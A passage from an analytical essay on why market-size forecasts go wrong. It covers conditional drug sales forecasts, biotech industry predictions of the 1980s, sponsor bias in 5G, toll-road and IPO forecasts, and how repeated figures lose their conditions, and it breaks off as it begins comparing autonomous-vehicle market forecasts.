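The expected figure rises more than elevenfold between the first trial and the application, even though the estimate of demand has not changed. Two forecasts for one drug can therefore differ widely because one is a few years older, or because only one is conditional on approval.

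The approval rate is uncertain. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) traced individual drugs through trials held between 2000 and 2015 and found that 13.8% of those entering phase I won approval. At that rate, the drug's expected sales at the start of phase I would be $276 million, 1.75 times the figure in the table.

Adding up sales forecasts that assume approval can greatly overstate the size of a market. Suppose 50 companies each have a drug with a 10% chance of approval and sales of $2 billion if approved. The 50 forecasts add up to $100 billion, but expected sales are only $10 billion. The sum overstates expected sales by a factor of one divided by the probability of approval, which is ten here. If the probabilities differ, the divisor is their average, weighted by each drug's sales if approved.

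If 50 drugs in trials each have a 10% chance of success and would each sell $2 billion, their expected sales total $10 billion. If the trials are independent, there is about a 90% chance that between two and eight drugs will succeed, for total sales of $4 billion to $16 billion. Relative to expected sales, that range is much narrower than the range for a single drug, which sells either $2 billion or nothing. If all 50 drugs depend on the same theory of a disease and succeed or fail together, expected sales are still $10 billion, but there is a 90% chance that the field sells nothing and a 10% chance that it sells $100 billion.

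The sum can also be too high even if every drug succeeds. If five of the drugs treat the same disease and each company assumes it will win most of the patients, the total counts those patients several times.

### Interferon, insulin and growth hormone

In the 1970s scientists learned to put human genes into bacteria, which could then make proteins that had been too scarce to test as medicines. The most publicised was interferon, which helps cells resist viruses. In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, wrote that interferon sales would reach tens of billions of dollars a year if it proved broadly effective against viral diseases and cancers, but would be significantly lower if it worked against only one or two viruses.

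The office stated the condition but gave no probabilities, so readers could not calculate an expected value. Anyone who repeated the estimate without the condition was left with a forecast of tens of billions.

Many companies built up interferon production before anyone had shown what the drug was good for. *Pharmaceuticals*, a chapter of the office's 1984 report on commercial biotechnology, reported that clinical trials had failed to support many of the claims about interferon and that firms were beginning to pull back. Interferon later became a standard treatment for hepatitis C and multiple sclerosis, with annual sales in the billions of dollars but never the tens of billions.

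Insulin was much easier to forecast. Diabetics already bought insulin extracted from pigs and cows, so a forecaster could start from known sales. Eli Lilly brought bacterially made human insulin to market in 1982. *Pharmaceuticals* puts the whole American insulin market at $170 million in 1981 and gives an estimate of $345 million for 1985. The new product's advantages over animal insulin were still unproven, and much of its revenue would come from patients switching from animal insulin.

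A government programme gave growth hormone from human cadavers to about 1,600 American children a year. About 3% of children were thought to have delayed growth, and advisers to the biotechnology company Genentech speculated that up to a third of them might benefit from the hormone. That would be up to 1% of all children, or roughly 600,000 in the United States at the time, nearly 400 times as many as the programme treated. The larger figure depended on the hormone helping these children, which no trial had yet shown.

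### Forecasts for the whole industry

In the early 1980s, forecasters had to estimate the size of a biotechnology industry that had almost nothing on sale. *Biotechnology and the Third World* (Azad, 1984) reprinted two of their forecasts. Business Communications Company (BCC), which later estimated the size of the nanotechnology market, covered American sales in eight sectors, from diagnostic tests to mining. The London stockbroker Laing and Cruickshank gave figures for some sectors but marked agriculture, food and drink as impossible to quantify.

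Other forecasters did estimate the agricultural market for biotechnology. Hobbelink's *New Hope or False Promise?* (1987), a campaign booklet on biotechnology and poor countries, quoted a British forecast from 1983 and a later one from the seed consultancy L. William Teweles.

By the end of the 1980s, forecasts for 2000 covered the whole biotechnology industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Embryonic Biotechnology Promises Huge Earnings Despite Regulation* (1989) reported one by the Industrial Biotechnology Association, a trade group. Brozek's *Early Investors Remain Bullish On Biotech* reported two more from 1991, one by industry analysts and one by the President's Council on Competitiveness, a White House body.

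| Forecaster | Made | What it covers | For | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCC | By 1983 | US sales in eight sectors | 1990 | $13.4 billion |
| Laing and Cruickshank | By 1983 | Drugs, diagnostics, veterinary products, amino acids, waste treatment | About 1990 | $17.6 billion |
| British forecast | 1983 | Farming, food and drink worldwide | 1995 | $133 billion |
| Teweles | 1985 | Seeds improved by the new genetics | 2000 | $6.8 billion |
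| Industrial Biotechnology Association | 1989 | Industry sales | 2000 | $25–30 billion |
| Industry analysts | 1991 | Industry revenue | 2000 | $20 billion |
| President's Council | 1991 | Industry revenue | 2000 | $50 billion |

BCC assumed growth of 83% a year for nine years, starting from $59 million in 1981. Drugs made up $7.2 billion of its total for 1990. Laing and Cruickshank expected $8 billion from drugs by the early 1990s and noted that only one such drug, Lilly's insulin, was on the market. *Pharmaceuticals* gives an estimate of about $205 million for Lilly's American insulin sales in 1985, so nearly all of the $8 billion had to come from drugs regulators had not yet approved.

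The British forecast of $133 billion for farming is the outlier. BCC's three sectors for farming and food add up to $2.3 billion in 1990, one fifty-eighth as much. The two forecasts cover different years and areas. The British one probably also included older fermentation processes, since it gave $6.2 billion for 1985 and nobody had marketed a genetically engineered plant by 1987. Estimates of the bioeconomy have the same problem of deciding what to include.

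Another approach was to list what people already spent on products that engineered microbes might make. Azad reprinted such a list from a 1982 OECD study, which credited it to the Office of Technology Assessment, the biotechnology company Genex and the magazine IndustryWeek. The entries total about $27 billion a year, of which $12.6 billion is methane, the main component of natural gas. According to the list, genetic engineering would take over methane production in ten years, but gas companies kept drilling wells. Weighting methane by a 10% chance of success would have cut the total by about $11 billion.

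Biotechnology revenue in BCC's target year was far below its forecast. In late 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A ‘Biotechnology Revolution’ That Never Was*, nine genetically engineered drugs were on sale and earning nearly $1 billion a year, while more than a hundred others were in trials or awaiting approval. Brozek put the whole industry's revenue at $2 billion a year in the early 1990s, which would make BCC's forecast nearly seven times too high.

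But even the industry's current size was in dispute. The Industrial Biotechnology Association estimated sales of $600 million at the start of 1989. Another count put the 1988 revenue of roughly 900 American companies at about $13 billion, which would have suggested that BCC was right. But only about 400 of those companies were mainly in biotechnology, so the larger figure probably includes a lot of revenue from other business.

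The outcome for 2000 is clearer. American biotechnology companies had revenue of $20 billion in 1999, and of $33.6 billion in 2002 according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *Global context*. Steady growth between those years would put revenue in 2000 at about $24 billion. By that estimate, the 1991 analysts' forecast was a little low, the trade association's was a little high, and the President's Council's was too high by a factor of two. *The Status of the Infrastructure of Information Resources Supporting U.S. Biotechnology* cites a prediction of $40 billion to $100 billion for the United States, which was too high by a factor of 1.7 to 4.

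The match is rough because company revenue includes research fees from larger partners, which are not product sales, and leaves out engineered drugs sold by established firms such as Lilly.

Still, ten-year forecasts made around 1990 were much more accurate than BCC's forecast of about eight years, probably because some of the conditions had been met by 1990. In 1983, forecasters had to guess whether bacteria could produce useful new medicines at all. By 1989, nine such medicines had reached pharmacies, and forecasters could judge from them how much the next ones might earn.

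BCC's error looks smaller when measured in years. American biotechnology sales were about $7 billion in 1993, so they probably passed $13.4 billion around 1996 or 1997, six or seven years later than BCC forecast.

### Forecasts for single drugs

Errors in forecasts for individual drugs can cancel out in an industry total, so the individual forecasts are a harder test. In the best-known study, published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Cha, Rifai and Sarraf (2013) compared stock analysts' forecasts with the peak sales that drugs later reached. IQVIA, which sells forecasting services, summarizes the results in a post, *Commercial pharma forecasts are surprisingly inaccurate* (2020). The sample was 1,700 forecasts for 260 drugs. A year before launch, the forecasts were off by 71%, and many were more than 160% too high, or more than 2.6 times the drug's actual peak sales.

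According to Fierce Pharma's *Forget drug sales forecasts*, each extra year of sales history after a drug's launch improved the accuracy of sales forecasts by only a few percentage points. Six years after launch, the forecasts were still off by 45%.

A percentage error is larger for a forecast that is too high than for one that is too low by the same factor. An analyst who expects $10 billion from a drug that sells $1 billion is 900% too high, while one who expects $1 billion from a drug that sells $10 billion is only 90% too low, though both are off by $9 billion. An average of percentage errors therefore gives little weight to blockbusters that analysts underestimated, the drugs that matter most to an industry total.

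The study tested Wall Street analysts' forecasts, so it cannot show how well drug companies forecast their own drugs. A reader of *Spread the wings of uncertainty, the research drug version*, a post about the study on the forum LessWrong, objected that analysts have no great reputation for accuracy or neutrality, and wanted to see companies' internal projections and the forecasts that hedge funds trade on. But analysts' figures are the ones that newspapers and market reports can repeat, so their errors are the relevant ones for published forecasts.

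Later studies of drug launches are less pessimistic, though they use an easier test. L.E.K. Consulting's *Launch Monitor Lessons Learned* compared drugs' sales with the average analyst forecast just before launch and found that 40% of the drugs fell more than 20% short. A Deloitte study of 149 launches also found that many manufacturers missed expectations for a large portion of their products.

L.E.K. Consulting also found that drugs reach half their peak sales by their third year on average, and that early sales strongly predict the peak. An analyst with three years of data could therefore estimate the peak by doubling the latest figure. This is consistent with a 45% error after six years if early sales help distinguish large drugs from small ones but are a poor guide to the exact peak, which also depends on rival drugs and on new uses that doctors find later.

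These studies include only drugs that reached the market, so they leave out conditional forecasts for drugs that failed in phase II and sold nothing. Forecasts that allow for failure will be too low on average in any study of approved drugs. If an analyst gives a $2 billion drug a 52.4% chance of approval and publishes $1.05 billion, the forecast will look 48% too low once the drug is approved, even if the sales estimate and the probability were both right. It is therefore striking that so many forecasts in Cha, Rifai and Sarraf's sample were too high.

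### A few drugs earn most of the money

About one in five new drugs reaches $1 billion a year in American sales and more than half never reach $250 million, according to Fierce Pharma's *Failure to launch?*, which reported L.E.K.'s findings for drugs launched over 15 years. If 55 of 100 new drugs stay below $250 million, their combined annual sales are less than $13.75 billion. The 20 largest sell at least $20 billion, and in practice far more, because some sell many billions each. This distribution is *skewed*, meaning that average sales are well above those of a typical drug.

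Because drug sales are skewed, most forecasts can be too high even when their total is too low. Suppose analysts expect $1 billion from each of ten drugs. Eight sell $300 million, one sells $1 billion and one sells $12 billion. Eight forecasts were more than three times too high, yet the group sold $15.4 billion, not the $10 billion expected. If the largest drug had failed its last trial, the group would have sold $3.4 billion, and the total forecast would have been almost three times too high instead of too low.

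The number of new products is a poor guide to revenue. Bädeker, Ringel and Möller, in *2024 FDA approvals exceed average number but have lower sales projections*, found that American regulators approved 57 new drugs in 2024, slightly more than the average for the decade. The drugs' combined projected peak sales were $60 billion, well below past averages, because none was expected to be a very large seller.

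It is also hard to predict which drug will sell the most. In the examples of genetic engineering that Azad reprinted in 1984, interferon has its own entry, while erythropoietin, which makes the body produce red blood cells, is one of ten hormones listed together. By 2000 the biotechnology company Amgen was selling about $2 billion a year of its version of erythropoietin, mostly for patients with kidney failure.

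According to Citeline's *Only Half Of 2024’s Biggest Launches Belong To Big Pharma*, early forecasts for the biggest drugs tend to be too low because analysts often start cautiously and because they leave out later uses, which can lift a drug's sales above $5 billion a year.

The GLP-1 drugs fit both explanations. They imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and reduces appetite, and companies first sold them for diabetes. Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of semaglutide (sold as Ozempic for diabetes and Wegovy for obesity), had obesity sales of 5.7 billion kroner in 2019 and set a goal that year of doubling them by 2025. In March 2022, nine months after American regulators approved Wegovy, it raised the goal to more than 25 billion kroner. Its obesity sales were 41.6 billion kroner in 2023 and 65.1 billion, or about $9 billion, in 2024. The 2024 sales were 5.7 times the first goal and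 2.6 times the second, a year before the target date.

A company has reason to set goals it can beat, so these ratios probably overstate how far Novo Nordisk misjudged demand. But banks raised their forecasts too. In 2022, Morgan Stanley forecast that worldwide sales of obesity drugs would be a little over $50 billion in 2030. In 2024, it raised that forecast to $105 billion. Lilly's rival drug, tirzepatide, went on sale in 2022 and had $16.5 billion in sales in 2024 for diabetes and obesity together.

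Forecasters had good reason for their earlier caution. Analysts had once expected Sanofi's obesity drug rimonabant to bring in billions of dollars a year, but American regulators never approved it, and European regulators suspended it in 2008 over psychiatric side effects. In 2015, a forecaster could reasonably have predicted tens of billions of dollars in sales for a safe drug that cut a patient's weight by 15%, while giving such a drug only a small chance of reaching the market. The most likely outcome was a small market for obesity drugs, and that forecast held for years, until trials showed that Wegovy could safely take off that much weight.

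A few hits can also distort forecasters' track records. Fierce Pharma's report on the 2013 study listed Lilly among the companies that seemed worst at putting research money into drugs that would pay off. Ten years later, Lilly had one of the best-selling drugs in the world. When returns are this skewed, a ranking based on a decade of launches may reflect who happened to have a blockbuster more than who forecast well.

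Forecasts for drugs still in development rose after the success of GLP-1 drugs. According to ChemDiv's *Blockbuster potential drugs ruled the 2024 pipeline with 53% rise over 2023*, which reports Deloitte's annual review of 20 large drug companies, the number of late-stage drugs with forecast peak sales above $1 billion rose by 53% in 2024, and GLP-1 drugs pushed up the average forecast. Many of the new candidates target the same patients, and some will fail, so adding up these conditional forecasts would overstate total sales.

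## Who pays for forecasts and how the numbers spread

Many of the drug forecasts that Cha, Rifai and Sarraf collected were far too high. Random errors should fall in both directions, so when most fall in one, either the method is flawed or someone gains from the error. A *sponsor* is whoever pays for a forecast or gains from its publication, and sponsors don't all want the same thing.

Clients usually commission a study with a use for it in mind. Intel paid for the $7 trillion forecast for self-driving vehicles, and Cisco paid for the University of Texas study of the "Internet Economy". Both companies sell equipment that these markets need. A client can get a high figure without asking for one, because it chooses the question and the consultant knows the client awards the next contract.

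A research firm earns money from detailed reports and advice, and uses its headline figures to advertise them. Joel Steckel argued in his article for NYU Stern that most firms forecasting online shopping gained from optimism because they sold research or consulting to internet companies. A forecast of fast growth attracted attention and drew new companies into the business, each a possible client.

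A company selling shares wants investors to expect a large market, since that raises the share price. A company whose product the new technology would replace gains from a low forecast, which reassures its shareholders and weakens the case for rules that would speed up adoption.

### A commissioned forecast: 5G

In January 2017, before any commercial 5G mobile network existed, the research firm IHS Markit forecast that 5G would enable $12.3 trillion of goods and services in 2035, or about 4.6% of the world's output. Qualcomm, which designs phone chips and licenses mobile patents, commissioned the study.

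The $12.3 trillion is the value of sales that 5G would enable, including the output of factories, farms and hospitals that would use it. Because it is measured as sales, it counts purchased inputs more than once. In a narrower forecast, the same study put the 2035 output of the businesses that build and run 5G, from chipmakers to network operators, at $3.5 trillion. It also forecast that 5G would add an amount the size of India's economy to world GDP over the fifteen years to 2035.

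The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, states its estimates in GDP terms. It has put 5G's benefit to the world economy at a little under $1 trillion in 2030, about a thirteenth of the IHS figure. Part of the gap arises because the IHS figure is for 2035. If the GSMA's benefit grew by 10% a year after 2030, it would reach about $1.5 trillion in 2035, still only about an eighth of the IHS figure.

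The GSMA's members sell 5G too, so both sponsors gain from a high number. Most of the gap between their forecasts comes from counting sales in one and value added in the other. If Qualcomm's interest had any effect, it probably influenced which figure from its study became the headline, since the same assumptions can produce all of them. A government deciding how much radio spectrum to release for 5G would need the GDP figure, minus what existing 4G networks would have added anyway.

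### Why forecasters who agree publish different numbers

Publicity can make forecasts differ even when nobody wants a high or a low one. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models forecasters who share the same information and agree on how likely each outcome is. Some of their customers follow them closely and reward accuracy, while others check only occasionally and choose whoever did best last time.

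Suppose ten research firms all think a market has a 50% chance of being worth $10 billion, a 30% chance of being worth $30 billion, and a 20% chance of being worth $100 billion. The firms that name the right figure will share $1 million of new business.

If all ten say $10 billion, each expects to gain 50% × $1 million ÷ 10, or $50,000. A firm that switches to $100 billion would have the prize to itself if it were right, so it expects 20% × $1 million, or $200,000. Firms keep switching until none can gain by moving, which happens when they are spread like this:

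| Forecast | Probability | Firms | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | 5 | $100,000 |
| $30 billion | 30% | 3 | $100,000 |
| $100 billion | 20% | 2 | $100,000 |

A firm that now moved from $10 billion to $100 billion would share the prize with two others and expect only $67,000.

The published forecasts differ tenfold although the ten firms believe the same thing. The number of firms publishing each figure matches that figure's probability, which is the general result of the model. A reader can therefore recover the shared belief from all ten forecasts, but learns very little from seeing one of them in a newspaper. The average of the ten, $34 billion, is the expected value.

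Laster and colleagues tested the model on twenty years of forecasts of American GDP. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly published figures far from it. The distance varied with the industry they worked in, as the model predicted. Forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity published the figures furthest from the average.

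Real forecasters don't all know the same things. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, gave each forecaster a private signal, such as a survey nobody else has seen. An honest forecast is then a weighted average of the private signal and what everyone knows. If r is the reliability of the private signal relative to the public information, the honest weight on the private signal is r ÷ (1 + r). In a contest with many rivals, where the closest forecast takes the prize, the weight becomes

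(√(r² + 4r) − r) ÷ 2

A forecaster who moves towards an unusual outcome gives up a little accuracy, but would share the prize with fewer rivals if that outcome occurred.

Suppose public information points to a $10 billion market and a firm's own survey points to $40 billion. If the two are equally reliable, an honest firm would publish $20 billion, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. In a contest, the firm would put 62% of the weight on its survey and publish $23.6 billion. If the survey is only a quarter as reliable as the public information, an honest firm would give it 20% of the weight and publish $13.2 billion, while a firm in a contest would give it 39% and publish $17.2 billion. A firm exaggerates its own evidence most when that evidence is poor, as it usually is for a new technology.

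Contests lead forecasters to exaggerate low signals as much as high ones, so the theory explains why forecasts spread out but not why so many are too high. Other motives push forecasts together. For example, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed is tempted to stay close to the common view. But the evidence they review, mostly on stock analysts' earnings forecasts, points towards exaggeration. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) later combined reputation, contests and plain bias in one model.

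Both models also assume that customers compare forecasts with outcomes. GDP figures arrive within months, but by the time anyone can check a market forecast for 2035, most readers will have forgotten it. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* looked back at predictions from the early and mid-1990s and found many hard to judge right or wrong because analysts had worded them so cautiously. In 1997, Gartner reviewed 400 of its own predictions from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate.

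When customers don't check past forecasts against what happened, a forecaster gets its publicity on the day it publishes. This rewards striking numbers, which for a new technology are usually high.

### Toll roads

Toll-road traffic forecasts give a much better test of sponsors' influence than technology-market forecasts, because traffic counters show within a year how wrong the forecast was. Robert Bain collected toll-road forecasts for the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's between 2002 and 2005. *Actual vs. Forecasted Toll Usage* (Prozzi, Flanagan and colleagues, 2008) summarises his results, and BITRE (2019), the Australian government's transport research bureau, adds figures for five Australian roads.

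| Sample | First-year traffic as a share of forecast |
|---|---|
| 32 toll projects (2002) | 73% |
| 87 toll projects (2004) | 76% |
| 104 toll projects (2005) | 77% |
| 183 roads, over 90% of them toll-free | 96% |
| 5 Australian toll roads | 55% |

Forecasts for toll-free roads were often wrong too. Half missed by at least 20%, some too high and others too low. According to PPIAF (2022), an infrastructure advisory body linked to the World Bank, the errors for toll roads and toll-free roads have a similar shape and spread, but those for toll roads are shifted towards overestimation. Bain attributed the shift to optimism.

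Because toll roads need investors, several parties have a reason to want high traffic forecasts. In IJGlobal's *US toll roads struggle to allocate traffic risk*, Bain says that public agencies inflate numbers to make a project's benefits exceed its costs. The contract then often goes to the highest bidder, who needs a forecast of strong revenue to justify the bid. PPIAF (2016) gives the same account and adds that projects compete harder for approval when public money is short.

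Lenders have the opposite interest. A bank gains nothing if traffic beats the forecast, but it may lose its loan if traffic falls far short. In Bain's 2002 sample, first-year traffic averaged about 90% of forecast on low-risk projects with bank-commissioned forecasts, compared with 73% for the whole sample. Some of that gap must come from the projects' low risk, because simple projects are easier to forecast whoever pays.

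Australia had the worst traffic-forecasting failures. *Travel Demand Forecasts* (Bain 2016) lists seventeen contributing causes, including large success fees for traffic consultants and promises of further work. Brisbane's Clem7 tunnel went into receivership in 2011 owing banks $1.3 billion, and the receivers sued the forecasters for $1.7 billion.

Forecasters can reach a high total without making up a figure. BITRE reprints Bain's list of 21 ways to inflate a toll-road forecast, which include dropping inconvenient observations as outliers, counting traffic in a busy month, and assuming that drivers will start using the road quickly. If a forecast multiplies its assumptions together, raising six of them by 5% each raises the total by 34%, slightly more than the average overestimate. Each of the six would look reasonable to a reviewer who checked it alone.

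Competitive bidding can also bias forecasts upward, even when every bidder is honest. If five companies bid for a road and each makes a forecast that is typically off by about a quarter in either direction, the company with the highest forecast can afford the highest bid, so it wins. The highest of five such forecasts is usually about a third too high, so traffic on the finished road is about 75% of the forecast, close to Bain's average.

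This cannot explain everything, since some roads in the samples did not go to the highest bidder. It also fits the Australian failures poorly. In the example, the second-highest forecast would typically be about 15% below the winner's, but Bain found that the Australian runners-up had forecast about half as much money as the winners.

Some of the bias probably comes from the models. In *Error and Optimism Bias in Toll Road Traffic & Revenue Forecasts*, Bain (2011) warned against blaming all bias on people. One fault BITRE describes is assigning the same value of time to every driver on a certain kind of trip. Suppose a $4 toll saves ten minutes, so it is worth paying for anyone who values an hour at more than $24. If 80% of drivers value an hour at $15 and 20% value it at $65, the average is $25. A model that uses the average predicts that every driver will take the toll road, when only a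 fifth would.

Experience with tolls also seems to make forecasts more accurate. Bain found that traffic fell short of forecast by an average of 42% in countries new to tolls and 19% in countries used to them. Bidders want to win in both, so the difference more likely reflects ignorance of how drivers respond to a toll than an incentive to inflate forecasts.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who led the study of the mostly toll-free roads, argued that technical faults cannot be the main cause of the errors. Technical errors should average out near zero and shrink as methods improve, and BITRE quotes his finding that they have done neither. But traffic on the roads in his study averaged 96% of forecast, so his claim that errors don't average out near zero fits toll roads better than roads in general. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism, which he calls self-deception, from deliberate misstatement, which he expects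 to explain more where political pressure is high.

Norway is an exception. Odeck and a colleague found its toll-road forecasts fairly accurate and its forecasts for toll-free roads generally too low. They suggest that years of scrutiny made toll-road planners careful. If so, the same kind of sponsor can produce good forecasts when someone checks them.

A traffic forecast that is 1.3 times the actual figure is disastrous for a road's lenders, but an error of that size accounts for only about 11% of a tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. However, traffic forecasters start from an existing population and existing roads, so they have far less room to bias their estimates than forecasters of a technology nobody has bought yet.

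### What companies tell investors before a listing

Companies selling shares have left a similar record. Before an *initial public offering* (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, its managers give a series of presentations to investors called a roadshow. American companies rarely put forecasts in the prospectus, the legal document for the sale, because the law that protects listed companies when their forecasts prove wrong does not cover IPOs. In *Finding an Alternative Path*, Alhusaini, Blankespoor and colleagues (2025) looked for forecasts in the roadshow slides instead.

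In a study of 942 roadshows from 2011 to 2020, 37.6% contained numerical targets. Most targets were ratios, such as operating profit as a share of revenue, that the company expected to reach once its business had matured. The slides usually gave no date for reaching them. The median company expected its operating profit ratio to improve by 44 percentage points.

Only 13% of the companies with such a target reached even its low end in any year after listing. About half the companies beat their targets for gross profit, which deducts only the direct cost of what a company sells, so those targets were close to unbiased. About a third beat their targets for revenue growth.

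This pattern makes sense if the managers' optimism was about the company's future size. A company with large overheads becomes profitable when its sales outgrow them, so a target for operating profit implies a forecast of how large the company will become. Gross profit depends much less on size. The managers were equally well informed about both measures, but their optimism appeared mainly in targets that depended on the company becoming large.

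Shares in companies that gave more targets rose further above the initial offer price by the end of the first day's trading. In the second and third years, companies that came closer to their targets had better share returns on most of the measures, which suggests that investors had believed at least some of the targets. Alhusaini and colleagues describe these results as correlations. A company with good prospects may both publish more targets and attract more buyers.

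Analysts generally forecast lower profits than the companies' targets implied, so they did not simply copy the targets. But their forecasts agreed more closely when a company had given more targets. Close agreement among analysts can therefore come from a shared source, which in this case was too optimistic.

Companies often state a total addressable market in their prospectuses. In its 2019 prospectus, Uber claimed $12 trillion for its three lines of business, about 15% of world GDP and nine times the top of the range Gurley had defended five years earlier. Its bookings for rides and food delivery in 2024 came to about 1.3% of that figure. Airbnb claimed $1.2 trillion, twice what the world's hotels earned in 2019. SpaceX and Anthropic have since made large market claims too.

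In MIT Sloan Management Review's *IPO Disclosures Are Ripe for Reform*, Cohen, McCarthy and Damodaran, the finance professor who valued Uber in 2014, propose "triggered disclosure". A company could still publish a total addressable market, but doing so would oblige it to publish more:

- how many people would want its current products at current prices, and how it measured this
- what share of the market it expects to win, and by when
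- updates of these figures in its later reports

Requiring a stated price would rule out much of Uber's $12 trillion estimate. The company's narrower estimate, its "serviceable" market, included every trip under 30 miles in 57 countries, without accounting for how many people would pay Uber's fares. Peloton, which sells exercise bikes, based its estimate on extensive surveys. Requiring a date would matter as much, because nobody can show that an undated claim was wrong.

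Cohen et al. oppose banning such claims because they think less informed and less scrupulous people would supply the numbers instead. Ideally, they would have a reputable research firm do the measuring, but this is the weakest part of the plan. A firm that the company chooses and pays has the same incentives as any other commissioned consultant. According to *A Fair Disclosure* (Rukhaiyar, 2023), India's market regulator has already had to act against third-party reports that described companies too favorably in IPO documents. The plan's requirement that companies predict their market share should do more good, since managers would have to answer for a figure that investors can check. Some companies would probably drop the market claim to avoid the risk of a lawsuit, and investors would lose little.

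### Low forecasts from incumbents

Oil producers' forecasts for electric cars were lower than most others. In 2015 OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, expected about 46 million electric cars on the world's roads in 2040. By 2017 ExxonMobil expected about 100 million in 2040, while BloombergNEF, which sells research on clean energy, forecast 530 million. BloombergNEF's clients include companies that profit from the switch to electric cars, so it had an interest in higher forecasts.

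The world had about 58 million electric cars by the end of 2024, so it passed OPEC's 2015 figure at least fifteen years early. But the low figure doesn't prove that oil interests shaped the forecast. A year later, OPEC raised its forecast nearly sixfold to 266 million, above the roughly 150 million that the International Energy Agency, which advises mostly oil-importing governments, then expected for 2040. Forecasters with no oil to sell also underestimated solar power many times over. The same habit of assuming slow growth could explain most of OPEC's first error, though its interest in oil gave it less reason to question the result.

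### How numbers lose their conditions

A forecast usually comes with a date, a definition and a list of assumptions, but people who repeat it tend to keep only the number. In the late 1990s executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, described internet traffic as doubling about every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in its 1998 report *The Emerging Digital Economy*, so anyone could then cite the government as the source.

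Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T's laboratories, checked the claim. They estimated that traffic on the main American networks rose from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996. It had doubled every 112 days, so the claim had once been nearly right. But they found that from 1997 onwards traffic only about doubled each year.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows 12.6-fold in a year and nearly 2,000-fold in three years, while traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. A telephone company that planned its network on the popular 100-day figure at the end of 1997 would have overestimated traffic at the end of 2000 by a factor of about 250. Carriers laid far more cable than they could use, and many went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002, though heavy debts and falling prices also hurt them.

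People were repeating a claim that had been true for two unusual years as if it were always true of the internet. WorldCom sold network capacity and had no reason to correct it. Coffman and Odlyzko worked at AT&T, a competitor with interests of its own, but they published their estimates year by year and explained their methods, so others could check them.

Old forecasts can also remain available after the forecaster has revised them. In May 2000 Gartner told the Wall Street Journal that it was cutting its forecast for online shopping by about 35%. Steckel found the original still on Gartner's website in September, so a reader could have quoted it accurately without knowing that Gartner had abandoned it.

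Repetition can make one source look like several. eMarketer combined other firms' published figures using a secret formula, so a high estimate from one firm could reappear in eMarketer's total as if it were further evidence. Steckel saw no good reason for the secrecy, since a firm could publish its whole method and still protect its business by keeping the raw data private.

Forecasts are usually repeated without their disclaimers. The sample prospectus that Rukhaiyar quotes claims a $65 billion market growing to $110 billion in 2025, but warns elsewhere that the underlying data may not be accurate or complete. A newspaper would print the forecast without the warning.

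### Telling knowledge from bias

Sponsors may also know more than outsiders, since a company's managers have seen its costs, test results and customer complaints. Alhusaini and colleagues cite the old argument that even a biased forecast from managers is useful, because investors can adjust for the bias. Ignoring every forecaster with a stake in a new product would mean ignoring most of the people who understand it.

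Bias and lack of knowledge produce different patterns of error in past forecasts. Suppose one sponsor forecast sales of $2 billion, $20 billion and $200 billion for three products that later sold $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. Its forecasts were all twice too high, but they ranked the products correctly, and halving them would have given the exact sales. Another sponsor forecast $10 billion for each product. Its errors average zero on a logarithmic scale, but its forecasts gave no information about which product would sell more.

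Comparing many past forecasts with outcomes can show whether the average error favours the sponsor and whether, after correcting for that bias, products with higher forecasts sold more than an outsider would have predicted. An insider's forecasts can be biased and still contain information that an outsider's lack, as seems to have been the case recently with AI company leaders' forecasts about their own field.

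Ottaviani and Sørensen's work suggests a further check for exaggeration. An honest forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. If a forecaster's figures tend to be too high when they are above the common view and too low when they are below it, the forecaster is giving too much weight to private evidence. Moving each forecast part of the way back toward the common view corrects for this.

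None of these tests reveals motive. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, showed that standard tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who loses more from errors in one direction than in the other. For example, a manager who fears running out of stock more than having some left over will sensibly forecast high. To identify the sponsor's influence, a researcher has to compare forecasts made with the same information but different incentives, such as those a bidder and a bank commissioned for the same road in the same year.

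Readers can correct a biased forecast without knowing the forecaster's motive. Flyvbjerg recommends *reference class forecasting*, which adjusts a new forecast using the record of similar ones. In Bain's largest sample of toll roads, actual traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, with a standard deviation of 26 percentage points. A forecast of 100,000 vehicles a day therefore becomes 77,000, with a wide range around it. Bain stresses that correcting for bias does not reduce the random error.

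The method takes far more work for new technologies because the forecasts are for many years ahead and market definitions often change before then. Without a track record to check, a reader can still compare forecasts of the same quantity from sponsors with opposite interests, such as OPEC's and BloombergNEF's forecasts for electric cars. Where two such forecasts overlap, the agreement is unlikely to come from either sponsor's interest.

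## Autonomous vehicles: one set of forecasts taken apart

Forecasts for self-driving vehicles range from a few billion dollars to several trillion, and some are now old enough to compare with what happened. The highest, from Intel (2017), is $7 trillion in 2050. That is a thousand times the lowest, a 2025 Goldman Sachs forecast for American robotaxis (driverless taxis that passengers order through an app) in 2030.

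Engineers grade automation in levels. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3 the driver can look away in some conditions, such as on a highway in clear weather. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a defined area, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, and nobody sells a Level 5 car.

### The forecasts side by side

One widely copied forecast puts the market for fully autonomous vehicles at $38.6 billion in 2030, with $21.7 billion for delivering goods and $16.9 billion for carrying passengers. EV Design & Manufacturing's *Fully autonomous vehicles* (2021) took it from the research firm Allied Market Research. The forecast assumes growth of 67.8% a year from $1.0 billion in 2023. The article does not indicate whether these amounts are fares and delivery charges or the price of the vehicles.

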